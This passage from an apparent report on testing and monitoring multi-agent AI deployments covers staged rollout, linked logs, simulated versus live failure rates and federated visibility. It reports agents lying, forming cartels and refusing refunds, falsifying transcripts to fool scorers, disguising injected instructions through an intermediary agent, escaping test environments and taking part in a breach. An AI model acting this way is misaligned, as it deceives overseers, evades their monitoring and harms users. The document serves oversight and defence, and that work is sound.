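This makes the failure rate hard to interpret. One of the ten runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. But runs that build on earlier ones are not independent, and most of the 19 actions came from a sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or to what extent the agents believed the situation was a fictional test.

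A test that resets everything between runs can't reveal this kind of cooperation, because it removes what earlier agents left. A safer way to look for it is to put a copy of a code-sharing site inside the sandbox, keep its contents between runs, and check whether later agents use them.

### What developers' system cards cover

Developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a document called a system card. On 26 August 2026, Anderson reported that these cards contained almost no multi-agent tests. The exceptions were some basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which agents compete. Neither kind of test shows whether agents that are supposed to work separately will start to cooperate.

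Even one multi-agent test can reveal a side effect of training. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

### Releasing agents in stages

An operator can combine the earlier tests with live observation as follows:

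1. Before release, write down the properties to check, the failure rates that the simulation predicts, and who has the authority to stop the agents.
2. Start with a few agents and a few customers, and increase one of these numbers at a time.
3. Log every message and every change to shared data, with identifiers that connect them.
4. Before each increase, compare the live rates of failures and near misses with the predictions.
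5. Repeat the relevant tests when a model, a tool or the population of agents changes.

People with the authority to stop the agents need a deadline for deciding whether to use it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Suppose the refund shop's ledger now rejects any credit above the cap. A race then leads to a rejected credit instead of an overpayment, so the shop can count races without losing money. A trial with two agents would produce none, because the race needs three. With three agents, the rate calculated earlier was about 3.5 races per 100,000 account-days. At that rate, a trial on 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 accounts would need 86 days to have a 95% chance of showing at least one race, and a trial on 10,000 accounts would need about nine days. A first week without races is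 therefore weak evidence about what will happen after a full release.

To limit the spread of a message between agents, the operator can stage the deployment differently, starting with several small groups of agents that can't contact one another and connecting them only after testing each group. Microsoft Research also suggests limiting how many times agents can forward a message, and quarantining agents when a message seems to be spreading.

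### Logs that connect the agents

As noted earlier, the log has to record readings as well as credits. If the ledger also has a version number that goes up with every credit, the refund race looks like this:

| Entry | Agent | Action | Ledger version at the time | Based on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Reads $0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | A | Requests $100 credit | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | Reads $100 | 1 | – |
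| 4 | C | Reads $100 | 1 | – |
| 5 | B | Requests $100 credit | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | C | Requests $100 credit | 2 | 4 |

Entry 6 relies on a reading of version 1, but the ledger had already reached version 2. A program can find every such mismatch. If a request exceeds the cap without such a mismatch, the fault was the agent's rather than a result of timing.

The software that delivers the messages should attach the identifiers, because agents may not pass them on. In Microsoft's test of invisibility, the agent in the middle rewrote the attacker's short instruction as a friendly questionnaire. A search for the original text would not have connected the two messages.

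Checking each agent's log separately isn't enough either. Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for several Claude agents. The campaign's purpose became visible only when someone looked at the subtasks together.

Agents also must not be able to alter the logs. In the OpenAI tests, some agents tried to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see. A second record, kept by the shared ledger or server, would help an operator check whether agents had altered the logs.

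### Comparing live and simulated rates

With 100,000 accounts, the simulation predicts about 24 rejected credits a week from races. If that prediction is right, the number should fall between 15 and 34 in about 95% of weeks. If the simulation left out the bursts of requests described earlier, the true rate is 8.4 in 100,000 and the expected number is 59, so one week's count would probably reveal the mistake.

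The shop would find it sooner by counting near misses, in which the last two requests on an account come less than a minute apart. The simulation predicts about 208 of these a day. The bursts would raise this to about 308, a difference the shop could detect on the first day. Near misses are also useful in a small trial, which may not produce any failures.

A match between the simulated and real totals is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because two errors can cancel out. If the real agents respond faster than the simulated ones but customers send more bursts, the totals may still match. The shop should therefore also compare delays and arrival times separately.

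Operators can also use the comparison to decide when to retest. An operator knows when it changes its own agents, but a sudden change in live rates may be the only sign that an outside agent has a new model. Changes to tools are another reason to retest. When OpenAI restricted its package server, for example, agents found another way to leave messages. A network can also lose its resistance to attacks as new agents join. If the agents on Microsoft's platform refused attacks because they had read a forum post, new agents that never read it may be as vulnerable as the first ones were.

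### When nobody sees the whole network

All of this is easiest for an operator that runs every agent. In the federated and open settings described at the start, Reid and colleagues expect control to depend more on shared frameworks, possibly including common message identifiers, and on public infrastructure, such as standards for identifying agents. Their August 2026 report also identifies risks that no existing organisation is in a position to control.

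One participant in a live network may see little of its traffic. Suppose ten firms run equal numbers of agents in a marketplace, and the agents message each other at random. Each firm can log only the messages its own agents send or receive, or 19% of the total. An attack through an intermediary takes at least two messages, one from the attacker to the intermediary and one from the intermediary to the target. A given firm would see both in only about 11% of cases, nearly always because it ran the intermediary.

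The evidence in the Hugging Face incident was similarly split between two companies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* acknowledges that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, puts the number of recovered agent actions at about 17,600. But the agents had used a server inside OpenAI to plan the attack, so Hugging Face could not see the planning. OpenAI had the agents' messages but did not connect them to the break-in until four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

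According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents faked results, escaped from test environments or did things their users had not intended. To calculate a failure rate from that number, METR would need to know how many runs took place and how many incidents nobody noticed or reported. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.
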